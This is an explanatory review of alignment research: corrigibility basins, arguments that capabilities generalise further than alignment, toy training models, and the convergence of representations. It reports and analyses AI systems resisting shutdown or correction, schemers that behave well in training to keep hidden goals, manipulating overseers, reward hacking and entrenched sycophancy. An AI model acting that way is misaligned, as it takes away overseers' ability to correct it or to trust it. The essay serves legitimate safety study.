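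One critic of the review expected progress to be gradual, so that developers could keep adding whatever was missing from the training data as each model became slightly more capable than the last. The reviewer replied that people went from stone tools to nuclear weapons over 100,000 years with much the same brains. By the same reasoning, an AI that accumulated knowledge could change a great deal between training runs. He thought its good motives might survive this, depending on details of the algorithm that nobody yet knew.

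### A basin made of revisions

The view that alignment corrects itself requires less of the first system. Its best-known statement is *Corrigibility* (2017) by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He uses the word broadly, to describe an AI that helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control.

He has in mind an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences, for example by choosing whichever action it predicts the overseer would be happiest with. It turns off when the overseer presses the button because that's what the overseer wants at that moment. It doesn't need a very accurate picture of human values to predict that people don't want their AI to lie to them or disable its off switch.

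A corrigible agent would also help to build its successors. Even if it had only a rough idea of the overseer's preferences, it would want its successors to share the preferences themselves, because it would know that the overseer wants the next version to understand them better. An agent with its own goals would normally want its successors to share those goals, including any mistakes in them. Christiano compares the corrigible case to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because small errors tend to be corrected.

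We can model this with a sequence of versions. Let $d_k$ be the distance between the goals of version $k$ and the intended ones. Each revision leaves a fraction $c$ of the old error and adds a new error $e$:

$$d_{k+1} = c\,d_k + e$$

With $c = 0.5$ and $e = 0.1$, an error of 1 falls to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.3, and settles at 0.2. If nobody corrects the old errors, $c$ is 1 and the total grows by 0.1 with every revision. If any system with an error above 2 resists correction, a sequence that starts below 2 still settles at 0.2, but one that starts above 2 gets steadily worse, so 2 is the edge of the basin.

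This is a basin of attraction in the strict sense, but its steps are revisions of the system rather than gradient descent updates to a network's weights. In each revision, the AI and its overseers look for faults and then retrain, redesign or replace the system. One revision may include a whole training run with a new loss and a larger network, and gradient descent within that run is not guaranteed to favour corrigibility.

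One commenter compared the idea to a space probe that accepts new software by radio. Engineers can change almost anything about it from the ground, including the programming language it accepts. But if they upload software that doesn't work, the probe may no longer respond to any signal. The engineers make all the corrections, as long as the probe can still receive and install them.

Christiano admits that some small changes to a mind would take it out of the basin, so developers have to choose a kind of agent whose likely errors are recoverable. He also admits that learned corrigibility could fail in unfamiliar situations. His main remedy is adversarial training, in which developers search for cases that make the system fail and train it on them. He doesn't rely on an agent that accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term goals, since a slight difference in goals would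 then make it an adversary. *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI* (2024) adds that people can turn partial alignment into full alignment if they are careful and the AI gets smarter slowly enough.

Sceptics object that a mind can drift in a huge number of ways, all of which have to correct themselves. If there were 1,000 independent kinds of drift, each with a 99% chance of correcting itself, the chance that all of them did would be about 1 in 23,000. Proponents reply that the kinds of drift aren't independent. Training and self-modification tend to change a system in relatively few ways, and the basin only has to be stable against those.

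### An AI that reasons its way to alignment

Roger Dearnaley suggests in *Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* (2024) that a capable AI could work out for itself that it ought to be better aligned. It would need to accept four points:

- Fallible people gave it its goals, so the goals may be wrong.
- Those people would want its goals to match theirs.
- For something that people have built, this match is the correct design, and any mismatch is a fault to be fixed.
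- When its wishes conflict with theirs, it should do what they want.

*Alignment has a Basin of Attraction* argues that the basin is moderately large because these points are simple, and that developers would have to make a blunder on the scale of leaving the wings off an aeroplane to miss it. A reader asked in the comments whether such blunders might be normal when people try something for the first time.

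The hardest step for the AI is to accept new goals. Suppose it has goals $U$ and is considering a change to $U'$. The change is bad by the standards of $U$ and good by those of $U'$. Dearnaley points out that the AI can predict both judgments in advance, so neither is evidence about which goals are closer to what people intended. To find that out, it should research what people value.

This is a reply to the Goodfire essay's point that almost any goal is a fixed point when an agent judges changes by its current goals. But the reply works only for an agent that already cares what people intended. An agent that wants red tokens could agree that its makers meant it to want blue ones and still collect red ones.

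Dearnaley's longer essay, *Requirements for a Basin of Attraction to Alignment*, acknowledges that the AI must be willing to change its goals and must care about what people want, and that its revisions must move it towards alignment without taking it out of the basin. He imagines a scale from an AI that cares only about its creators' interests to one as selfish as an evolved animal. Near the unselfish end, the AI accepts that its remaining selfishness is a design flaw and removes it. Near the selfish end, it may follow every step of the argument and reply that it's happy to be a mistake. A balance point between the two forms part of the edge of the basin.

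He doesn't estimate where this point lies, but says it must allow for more than a tiny amount of selfishness. He also warns that a language model trained only on a large amount of human writing would probably pick up human self-interest, and that an AI that wanted people to treat it as a living being would almost certainly be outside the basin. So his argument doesn't imply that ordinary pretraining leads to alignment.

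As evidence, Dearnaley reports that GPT-4 gave sensible answers when he asked whether people would want a misaligned AI to correct its goals. He first concluded that GPT-4 was already inside the basin, then decided after further questions that it was close but perhaps not quite there. These answers are evidence that GPT-4 understood the argument, but not that it cared. An AI inside the basin could also still be dangerous, because Dearnaley's definition allows for one that wipes out humanity and only later realises its mistake.

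### Is corrigibility unnatural for a capable agent?

*Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* (2025) reproduces material from the online resources for Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It explains why they expect corrigibility to weaken as AI becomes more capable. They argue that a system has to find ways round obstacles to solve hard problems, and a person trying to correct it is often an obstacle. They think the system will use the same kind of thinking to find clever technical solutions and to get round its developers' constraints.

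Yudkowsky and Soares think the difficulty MIRI's researchers had with the off switch affects any system that learns its preferences from people. Such a system might remove the part of itself that does the learning, or manipulate people into expressing preferences that are easy to satisfy. It might also predict what it would eventually learn, adopt those preferences immediately and stop listening to people. The last possibility is a problem for Dearnaley's proposal, because an AI that had misjudged where its research into human values would lead might ignore people who pointed out the mistake.

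Christiano's agent does what its overseer currently wants, so it lacks the usual incentive to protect its goals and would protect them only if the overseer wanted it to. Yudkowsky worries that an AI could follow a simple principle of corrigibility while weak, then reinterpret it in some extreme way once it was more intelligent. Christiano expects corrigibility to influence how the system reasons, rather than be a rule that the system examines and reinterprets. They disagree about how the minds of future systems will work, and neither side's toy examples can resolve that.

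As a compromise, *Simplifying Corrigibility* suggests defining corrigibility only as not resisting shutdown. That may be easier to achieve than everything on Christiano's list. But a system that merely allowed people to switch it off wouldn't help them find its faults, so they would have to do all the correcting themselves.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms, another researcher at MIRI, agrees that an AI's other goals give it reasons to resist correction. In *0. CAST* (2024), he therefore proposes making corrigibility its only goal. The AI would work on a cure for cancer only because the people in charge wanted one, so shutting it down wouldn't frustrate any desire of its own for a cure. If its corrigibility were slightly flawed, it should help people repair the flaw. Harms doesn't expect ordinary training on people's immediate preferences to produce such an AI, and he thinks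 AI companies are wrong to train for corrigibility as one aim among several. He also warns that a corrigible AI would be very easy to misuse.

Even in 2024, Harms wasn't sure that the pull towards corrigibility would be stronger than the pull away from it that Yudkowsky describes, and he has since become more pessimistic. He had proposed a formula for corrigibility that measured how much a person's choices affect what happens. It took the value of the outcome in one imagined case and subtracted the value of the outcome in another, where the person's actions match their real values, as they normally do in life. An AI could therefore get a high score by making the world terrible whenever the person's actions matched their real values.

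He also came to think that the basin picture hides a difficulty, because a system can be nearly corrigible in its behaviour and still be a long way from a fully corrigible design. For example, if no network of its kind can be perfectly corrigible, developers will have to switch to a new architecture and build an almost entirely new mind. A change that large could easily take them out of the basin.

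Jeremy Gillen, who persuaded Harms on this point, makes a broader objection in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025). He compares AI developers to shipbuilders who can test only on a lake. They can fix every leak they see there, but the ship has to survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. To prepare it for that, they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake. Developers likewise test an AI before it has run large research projects, redesigned parts of itself or thought hard about what it wants. Even an honest AI can't warn them about a desire it will discover only after long reflection.

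In the model of successive versions, suppose the initial error is 1 and only half of it shows up in tests. If each revision halves the visible part and adds no new errors, the visible error falls from 0.5 to 0.25 to 0.125 and on towards zero. The total error stays above 0.5, because the revisions never correct the hidden half.

Gillen grants that every fault people find and fix improves their chances a little, and that better tools for looking inside networks would reveal more faults, but he thinks this approach is almost certain to fail. He reached that estimate by imagining designs that would pass every available test and go wrong later, and he admits that someone looking for such flaws may give too much weight to implausible ones. In the discussion of *0. CAST*, one reader argued that corrigibility has a weaker and less reliable advantage than the word "basin" suggests, but that the advantage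 is still important.

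## Four formal versions of the claim

The proponents never state their claim mathematically. Soares describes an attractor well with a free parameter, but he doesn't define the process that ends in the well or say how to compare the strength of two wells. At least four precise claims fit what he and others have written, and some of them could be true while others are false.

### A probability over training setups

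The simplest way to make the claim precise is as a pair of probabilities. Let $s$ be a training setup, meaning one combination of starting weights, data, loss function and optimiser, and let $\mu$ be a probability distribution over setups. The claim is then that

$$\Pr_{s\sim\mu}(\text{capable}) \approx 1 \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{s\sim\mu}(\text{aligned}\mid\text{capable}) \approx 0$$

A setup picked according to $\mu$ will almost certainly produce a capable system, but very few of the capable systems will be aligned.

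Both numbers depend on the choice of $\mu$. Turner and Tadepalli prove a related result in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022). They show that for a broad class of decision rules with an adjustable setting, such as a goal, most settings lead to whichever set of outcomes is larger. In one of their examples, the setting is a number from 1 to 6, and the rule chooses A if the number is 1 and B otherwise. Five of the six settings lead to B, but someone who wants A only has to set the number to 1.

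A forum post, *counting arguments in ai safety*, uses an old puzzle to illustrate the problem. An equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and we draw a random chord of the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two end points at random. It is 1/2 if we choose a random point along a radius and draw the chord through that point at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if we choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. "Random" has no definite meaning here until someone specifies how to choose the chord.

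One reader replied that friendly goals would be rare under almost any distribution over minds, unless someone put a lot of specific information into the distribution. The post's author answered that hardly any of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would give it legs, but it isn't hard to find a selection process that reliably produces legs. Both points seem right. Developers do put a lot of specific information into training, and the dispute is about whether it is the right information.

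A very broad $\mu$ doesn't help the proponents either. If it included every loss function anyone could write down, most would reward something like noise, and capable systems would be rare too. The claim is interesting only for the setups that developers might use, including their deliberate attempts at alignment, which can begin as early as pretraining. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) reports that changing the text about AI in a model's pretraining data can leave the model better aligned even after post-training.

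The same choice arises when developers test a finished system. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) represents what developers want as a distribution over requirements, each with its own loss function, data and maximum acceptable loss. Suppose losses range from 0 to 1, and developers want to catch any system that exceeds the maximum by more than 0.1 on more than 1% of the requirements. One of the paper's theorems implies that if they draw 600 requirements at random and test each on 35 fresh examples, such a system will pass every test at most 5% of the time. But the guarantee covers only requirements from the chosen distribution, and developers can't use the theorem to check whether that distribution captures what they want.

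### A model with one skill and one goal

A toy model makes it easier to compare the four versions. Suppose a system has only two adjustable numbers, its capability $c$ and its goal $g$. The loss on task $k$ is

$$L_k = \tfrac12(c-1)^2 + \tfrac12\,\varepsilon\,(g-m_k)^2$$

Every task rewards the same capability, $c=1$. Task $k$ also rewards the goal $m_k$, which may differ from the developers' intended goal, $g^*$. The number $\varepsilon$ controls how much the goal affects the loss. We can think of it as roughly the share of training situations in which different goals lead to different behaviour.

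If gradient descent takes very small steps, and we measure time as the number of steps multiplied by the step size, the two numbers change as follows:

$$c(t) = 1-(1-c_0)\,e^{-t}, \qquad g(t) = m_k+(g_0-m_k)\,e^{-\varepsilon t}$$

Here $c_0$ and $g_0$ are the starting values. Suppose both are 0, the task rewards the intended goal, $m_k=g^*=1$, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.01. By time 10, the capability gap has shrunk from 1 to $e^{-10}$, or about 0.00005, but 90% of the distance from $g$ to $m_k$ remains. The loss has fallen by more than 99%, from 0.505 to 0.004, so the developers might well stop there. If they continued training to time 500, $g$ would reach 0.993.

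### Where training ends

The dynamics version of the claim is about the end points of training. Let $T(s)$ be the weights in which setup $s$ ends, and let $W$ be any set of weights, such as those of all the capable networks. The share of setups that end in $W$ is

$$P(W) = \Pr_{s\sim\mu}\big(T(s)\in W\big)$$

The claim is that this share is close to 1 for capable networks and small for aligned ones. This version comes closest to Soares's statement that many different training scenarios teach the same lessons. If the setups differ only in their starting weights, $P(W)$ measures a basin of attraction in the strict sense. If the setups use different kinds of network, $W$ has to be defined by a shared property instead of by weights.

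Researchers could confirm this version by training many systems in realistic setups and finding that nearly all become capable while few end up with the intended goal. It would be false if abilities varied as much as goals, or if most setups that developers use led to the intended goal.

Whether the claim holds can depend on when training stops. In the toy model, suppose the starting goals are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the task rewards the intended goal of 1, and a system counts as aligned if its goal is within 0.1 of 1. At time 10, every system is capable but only 11% are aligned. At time 500, every system is capable and aligned.

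In a 2022 talk, *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Evan Hubinger distinguishes between high and low path dependence in training. With high path dependence, similar runs can produce very different models. He cites research in which copies of BERT, an early language model, sometimes handled new cases very differently despite being fine-tuned on the same data. With low path dependence, similar runs all reach essentially the same simple solution, as in grokking. He leans slightly towards low path dependence but considers both plausible.

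Even with low path dependence, the runs might all reach the same bad solution. Fine-tuning language models on harmful material, such as risky financial advice, can make them behave badly on other subjects too. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that different learning schedules made no meaningful difference to how misaligned the models became. The toy model predicts this for runs with the same $m_k$.

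### How much room aligned solutions take up

The volume version ignores the path of training and compares regions of weights. Among all the weights $\theta$ whose loss is at most some small number $\ell$, it asks what share belong to aligned systems:

$$V = \frac{\text{volume of }\{\theta : L(\theta)\le \ell \text{ and } \theta \text{ is aligned}\}}{\text{volume of }\{\theta : L(\theta)\le \ell\}}$$

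The claim is that only a tiny share of the low-loss region is aligned, although nearly all of it is capable. A counting argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith comes closest to this. Schemers are AIs that behave well in training so that they can pursue ulterior motives later. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal, but a system that behaves well for other reasons needs a fairly specific one. In this sense there are "more" schemers, so we should expect training to produce one, other things equal.

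Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope reply in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks can't generalise. They describe a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, out of 100 million possible problems. Almost every function that fits those examples gives wrong answers elsewhere, but the network solved new problems correctly. By rewarding failure on new data, researchers have also found networks that fit the training data perfectly but do no better than chance on anything else. Ordinary training doesn't find these networks, even though their weights are usually quite close to those it does find.

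This is a strong objection to counting functions or goals, but volume is a different measure. A single function might take up far more of weight space than a billion others combined. The addition example therefore shows that we can infer little from the number of possible bad goals, but it leaves open how much volume the good ones have.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, show how to estimate such volumes. They estimate how likely a random draw from the distribution of starting weights is to land in the region around a trained network where the network's outputs barely change. For Pythia 31M, a small language model, they put the chance at 1 in 10^360,000,000. Researchers could test the volume version by comparing such estimates for aligned and misaligned networks with equally low loss. A difference would matter only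 if training tended to find larger regions more often. Scherlis and Belrose think this is roughly true across separate low-loss regions but doubt that it holds within each one.

In the toy model, volume and dynamics can lead to different conclusions. If $m_k=g^*=1$, $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and the permitted loss is 0.005, the low-loss region is an ellipse in which capability is within 0.1 of its target and the goal is within 1 of the intended one. Every point in the ellipse is therefore fairly capable, but only 13% of the area has a goal within 0.1 of the intended one. Yet a run that starts anywhere in the ellipse is within 0.007 of the intended goal by time 500.

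If $\varepsilon$ is 0, the ellipse becomes an endless strip, and the share has no definite value. Scherlis and Belrose had the same problem in real networks, where some regions had infinite volume, which is one reason they measure with the starting distribution. That measure also correctly predicts the outcome of training in the toy model. The goal never moves if $\varepsilon$ is 0, so if starting goals are spread evenly between 0 and 2, the 10% of runs that start within 0.1 of the intended goal also end there.

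### What each step improves

The gradient version is about single steps of training. Let $C$ be a measure of general capability and $A$ a measure of alignment, both as functions of the weights. A small step of size $\eta$ that lowers the loss on task $k$ changes them by about

$$\Delta C \approx -\eta\,\nabla C\cdot\nabla L_k, \qquad \Delta A \approx -\eta\,\nabla A\cdot\nabla L_k$$

The claim is that $\Delta C$ is positive for nearly all the tasks developers use, while $\Delta A$ has no consistent sign. This is close to the argument about coherent agents in the review comment *Sharp Left Turn*. The claim would be false if ordinary tasks usually raised alignment as well, or if learning one task did not improve ability at others.

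In the toy model, every task pushes $c$ towards 1. A task improves alignment only if $m_k$ and $g^*$ are on the same side of the current goal, and even then the goal may later overshoot $g^*$ on its way to $m_k$.

Researchers often compare two gradients by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if the gradients point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposed. In *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, Yi, Li and colleagues (2025) compared the gradient of a user's fine-tuning task with the gradient of a loss meant to keep the model safe. The similarity was 0.02 when the user's data was harmless, −0.05 when a quarter of the examples were harmful, and −0.16 when all of them were. This fits the idea that ordinary tasks are nearly neutral with respect to alignment. But the safety loss measured only how well the model kept its existing responses to harmful requests,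 which is much narrower than having the right goal.

Numbers near zero are also hard to interpret in a large network, because any two directions in a space of billions of dimensions tend to be almost at right angles. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) reports similarities of about 0.006 across all of a model's weights even where there was a real relationship. An average can hide local conflicts as well. *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) therefore scores each attention head, one of the many small units that move information between words, by

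$$O(h) = \frac{1-\cos(g_{\text{safe}},\,g_{\text{util}})}{2}$$

where $g_{\text{safe}}$ and $g_{\text{util}}$ are that head's gradients for refusing harmful requests and for doing well on general benchmarks. The score is 0 if the gradients agree and 1 if they are opposed.

A single measurement can mislead even with two dimensions. At the start of the toy run with $m_k=g^*=1$, the downhill direction has a similarity of only 0.01 with the direction that improves alignment. By time 10, capability has almost stopped changing and the similarity is very nearly 1. A researcher who measured only at the start might conclude that training does not affect the goal, even though training eventually determines the goal completely.

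### What an agent corrects by itself

The self-correction version starts when the developers stop training. We can adapt the earlier model of successive versions to a deployed agent that revises itself, with $n$ counting the revisions:

$$1-c_{n+1} = r_c\,(1-c_n), \qquad g_{n+1}-g^* = r_g\,(g_n-g^*)$$

The claim is that $r_c$ is below 1, so errors in skill shrink, but $r_g$ is at least 1, so errors in the goal don't. Soares's comparison with people fits this version best, because people are eager to correct their beliefs but not to align their desires with reproduction.

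A value of $r_g$ below 1 across a wide range of starting goals would refute the claim. Changes in agents' goals would count against it only if they brought those goals closer to what people intended. Evidence for the claim wouldn't refute Christiano's basin argument, since the revisions he describes include corrections by human overseers.

Some experiments come close to testing this. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) fine-tuned open models to have particular faults, then trained them to be consistent with themselves. In one method, a model wrote three answers and learned from the one it was most confident in. In another, it learned from its own improved drafts. They compared how often each model misbehaved before and after the consistency training, and the ratio of the two rates is a rough stand-in for $r_g$.

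The training generally reduced reward hacking (exploiting flaws in a scoring procedure) and emergent misalignment (widespread bad behaviour that appears after training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour), but it usually made sycophancy worse. Depending on the method, only 12% to 42% of runs made the models less sycophantic.

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency removes faults that are easily disturbed and reinforces stable ones. They also prove that if higher-scoring answers are more likely to be bad, a model that picks the highest-scoring of several answers will give bad answers more often. For example, suppose 20% of a model's answers are sycophantic. If it always ranks those first, its pick from three answers will be sycophantic 49% of the time, but if it always ranks them last, the figure is under 1%. In the experiments, selection explained only part of the effect. Much of the improvement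 in the less stable faults came from training on the model's own answers without any selection. The single number $r_g$ is therefore too simple, because a model may correct one fault and entrench another.

Other work found that alignment got worse. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) reports that safety declined in every model after training on data it had generated itself. In *Alignment Tipping Process* (2025), initially aligned agents drifted towards unaligned behaviour as they adapted to experience. Some situations in the second paper's experiments repeatedly gave high rewards for breaking the rules, so its results partly show the effect of rewarding the wrong behaviour. Soares's comparison concerns a different case, in which an agent thinks about its goals and decides whether to keep them.

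### Three ways to get the wrong goal

People on both sides say that training "fails to instil" the intended goal, but this could mean three different things. In the toy model, suppose the intended goal is 1 and the system starts with $g=0$:

| Failure | $\varepsilon$ | Goal the task rewards | $g$ at time 10 | $g$ at time 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetermined goal | 0 | none | 0 | 0 |
| Slowly learned goal | 0.01 | 1 | 0.10 | 0.99 |
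| Wrongly rewarded goal | 0.01 | −1 | −0.10 | −0.99 |

In all three cases the system is almost perfectly capable by time 10, and its loss is close to zero.

If training doesn't determine a goal, the goal stays where it began, however long training lasts. As with the two rules for logarithms, more data of the same kind can't determine it, but examples on which the candidate goals differ can. Developers can also try to choose a better starting point. Hubinger points out a harder case, a system that behaves well only to get through training. It does as well as an aligned system on every training example, so adding more examples of the same sort can't distinguish the two.

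A slowly learned goal needs more training or more weight on the situations that matter. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) study a mouse that should find cheese in a maze. The cheese is usually in the top-left corner, so a mouse that always goes there does almost as well as one that looks for cheese. If 1% of the mazes have the cheese elsewhere, and the best possible score in each maze is at most 1, always going to the corner lowers the mouse's average score by at most 0.01. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that when such mazes are rare enough, training that gets within a small margin of the best score can still produce a mouse with the wrong goal. They don't prove that it usually will.

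Their remedy is to let an adversary pick the mazes in which the mouse falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps placing the cheese away from the corner. In theory this rules out the problem for every maze the adversary can choose, and in their experiments it made the wrong goal less common. In the toy model, this amounts to raising $\varepsilon$. At $\varepsilon=1$, the goal reaches its target as quickly as capability does.

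But if the task rewards −1, raising $\varepsilon$ only brings the system to the wrong goal sooner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the reward is correct in the unusual mazes, so their method isn't meant for this case. A self-driving car can have either problem. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua describe a car that learns to imitate human drivers. Dangerous situations are so rare that handling them badly hardly raises its average loss, and developers could correct this by giving those situations more weight. Many people also roll slowly through stop signs, and more data from the same drivers would make the car better at imitating this. That problem would remain even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, so developers would have to change what they reward.

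Slow learning is an advantage when developers can't trust their reward. A system that starts at the intended goal of 1 while the task rewards −1 still has a goal of 0.81 at time 10, but by time 500 it has fallen to −0.99. Developers should therefore start from a good goal and stop training early unless they trust their reward, in which case they should keep going.

In principle, researchers could tell the three failures apart by training systems from several different starting goals and testing them in situations that reveal their goals after training. If training leaves the goal undetermined, these goals will be as scattered as the starting ones. If the systems are learning the intended goal slowly, their goals will converge towards it. If training rewards the wrong goal, they will also converge, but towards a different goal.

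### Is alignment a narrow basin?

In the toy model, no single task has a narrow basin. If $\varepsilon$ is above zero, the loss is one smooth bowl, and its basin of attraction is the whole plane. Every starting point leads to $c=1$ and $g=m_k$, whether or not $m_k$ is the goal the developers intended. Near the minimum, the low-loss region is ten times wider in the direction of the goal than in the direction of capability.

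Strictly, then, "alignment is a narrow basin" is a claim about how many setups have $m_k$ near $g^*$:

$$\Pr_{k\sim\mu}\big(|m_k-g^*|<0.1\big)$$

If the rewarded goals are spread evenly over a range from −10 to 10, this share is 1%. If developers aim at $g^*$ and their errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, it is 68%, and it rises to 95% if they halve their errors. The landscape of each task is the same in all three cases, and only the developers' accuracy differs.

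They also train on many tasks at once. The average of the losses $L_k$ has its minimum at the average of the $m_k$. If a typical task misses by 1 and the errors on 100 tasks are independent, the average misses by only about 0.1. But if every task rewards flattery by the same amount, so does the average, however many tasks are added. An optimist can therefore accept that nearly every individual reward is wrong, as long as the errors mostly cancel, while a pessimist has to argue that the errors share a bias.

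### What the model leaves out

The toy model assumes that every task rewards the same capability, so it can't be evidence that capabilities converge. It also has only one minimum for each task, which rules out most of the path dependence that Hubinger describes.

Capability and goal are separate numbers in the model, but in a real network they share weights. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) describes how safety training can change weights along the same directions that support general abilities, making a network safer but less able. Learning a new skill might likewise disturb a goal. If a system came to store its goals in a different form, as the *Sharp Left Turn* comment suggests, no single $g$ would describe it both before and after the change.

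In the model, the goal is also a fixed number that has no effect on how the system responds to training. A capable system might work out which behaviour its developers reward and produce it deliberately to keep its existing goal. Its goal would then affect its loss in a way the formula doesn't allow.

Belrose and Pope would object to having a goal variable at all. They think a network learns many habits that depend on the situation, and that a goal is just a convenient description of the resulting behaviour. They also argue that a general planner with a separate slot for its goal would be inefficient, because it would have to keep information that is useless for its present goal. If they are right, $g$ is a summary of what the system does, and its behaviour in a new situation depends on which habits take over.

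## Whether separate training runs reach the same abilities

Much of the evidence for convergent capabilities concerns networks' internal representations rather than their abilities. If separately trained networks represent the world in the same way, they are probably learning the same things about it, and one might expect them to develop similar abilities. The first inference has held up fairly well, with corrections, but the inference from representations to abilities has not.

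### Comparing the insides of two networks

When a network processes a picture or a sentence, each of its layers turns the input into a long list of numbers, called a representation. Two networks may use lists of different lengths, so we can't compare the numbers directly, but we can compare which inputs each network treats as similar. Suppose we show two networks the same 1,000 photographs and find the ten photographs that each network places closest to a picture of a beagle. If six photographs appear in both sets, the beagle's score is 0.6. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average over all the photographs:

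$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_A(i)$ is the set of the $k$ items closest to item $i$ in network $A$. Identical sets give a score of 1, and unrelated networks score about $k/n$, or 0.01 in this example. To compare a vision model with a language model, researchers give the vision model pictures and the language model their captions. Papers on this subject call the score "alignment", but it is unrelated to a system's goals.

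*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung et al., 2024) compared 78 vision models with different architectures, data and training objectives. The models that could solve more tasks were more alike, while weak models differed from one another. Language models that were better at predicting text were also more similar to vision models. The paper proposes that networks trained on different data for different purposes converge on a shared statistical model of reality, which pictures and text both partially record.

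Huh and colleagues suggest three causes of convergence between models' representations. Fewer representations are good enough for many tasks than for a few, so models trained on more varied tasks have less room to differ. Larger networks are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. A bias towards simple solutions also leads large networks to the same solution among the many that fit. Huh and colleagues prove convergence for certain learners in an idealised world where a picture and a sentence each record everything about an event. Real captions leave out most of what is in a picture, and the highest similarity score between language and vision models was only 0.16. The researchers leave open whether this means weak similarity or strong similarity with some noise.

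### Corrections to the hypothesis

Some of the original trend came from how researchers measured it. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that measures of overall geometry give wider networks higher scores even when the representations are unrelated. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances to score high by luck.

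To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so they no longer match their pictures, and repeat the whole analysis many times. If the real score is 0.4 and only one shuffled score in twenty exceeds 0.3, the corrected score is (0.4 − 0.3)/(1 − 0.3), or 0.14. For one common measure of overall geometry, the correlation between a language model's ability and its similarity to vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45 after the correction. When similarity was measured by nearest neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. The researchers conclude that networks converge on which things are close together, but not on the distances between them.

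You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, found that the agreement between models extends beyond close neighbours. They joined all the items in each model's representation with the shortest possible set of links, then counted the links that two models shared. More capable models shared more links, even though the links span the whole data set. When the distances also had to match, similarity fell and its upward trend with capability flattened.

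The original test also used only 1,024 pairs of pictures and captions. Two models may pick the same neighbour for a picture of a car because the collection contains few other cars. Given millions of pictures, a vision model may find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million, and the score between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Scores between two language models or two vision models stayed between 0.35 and 0.62 in the enlarged collections. Models trained on pictures and models trained on text therefore seem to learn the same broad categories but arrange the items within them differently. Recent language models have also become better at reasoning without becoming more similar to vision models, contrary to the earlier trend.

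Agreement among language models matters more to the claim about capabilities than agreement between language and vision models. Koepke and colleagues report that six language models arranged captions within each category in nearly the same way, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. But such models are trained on much of the same text, so either the world or the shared data could explain the agreement.

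Networks trained on different data can differ considerably. *Language, Not Code Abstraction* (2026) compares networks trained on simple stories with networks trained on computer code. On two of four benchmarks, the story networks matched recordings of human brain activity better than the code networks, which did about as well as networks with random weights. The choice of test material also matters. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) notes that researchers have not agreed on what representations are converging to.

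### Similar representations with different abilities

*The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether similar networks can do the same things. It used three families of public language models, Pythia, Mamba and RWKV-4, with between 70 million and about 3 billion weights. All three were trained on the same text, divided into tokens in the same way, but they store earlier text differently. Pythia is a transformer, the most common design for language models. Its attention mechanism can access every earlier token, so its memory grows with the length of the text. Mamba and RWKV compress all earlier text into a state of fixed size.

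The families became more alike as they grew, with nearest-neighbour scores rising above 0.7, where chance is about 0.01. Chen and colleagues tested ability by hiding facts in ordinary text and asking each model to repeat one exactly. In one test, models of about 2.8 billion weights were given a 1,900-token text containing 16 facts, with the target fact near the start. Pythia was right 34.5% of the time, Mamba 5% and RWKV never. In a repeat with 1,000 trials, Pythia led Mamba by 32 percentage points. The three families ranked in the same order in all ten comparisons at matched size, although the gaps were usually smaller.

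Pairs of models with more similar representations tended to have larger gaps in retrieval ability. Across 74 pairs from different families, the rank correlation between similarity and the size of the gap was +0.48. Model size probably explains part of this, because small models are less alike and are all bad at retrieval, which keeps the gaps between them small. The correlation was still +0.30 after controlling for model size. This doesn't show that similarity causes gaps, but we can't infer equal ability from similar representations.

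Memory offers a straightforward explanation. Suppose a model reads $N$ unrelated facts of $b$ bits each and has to store them in a state of $B$ bits before it knows which one it will need. On average, the state can contain at most $B/N$ bits about each fact, so at least

$$b - \frac{B}{N}$$

bits are missing whenever this number is positive. With 8-bit facts and a 1,000-bit state, 100 facts fit. With 250 facts, there is room for only 4 bits of each, however well the model represents their meaning. Mamba's errors are consistent with this. The version with 1.4 billion weights retrieved 6.5% of facts from early in the text and 32.6% from near the end, while position made little difference to the largest Pythia model.

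Chen and colleagues also trained small networks from scratch. A network with a state of 64 numbers got 99.4% of answers wrong when it had to remember 128 facts. With one attention layer added and the state size unchanged, the error fell almost to zero after longer training. The second network had more resources because the attention layer adds memory, but the comparison does show that the first network lacked memory.

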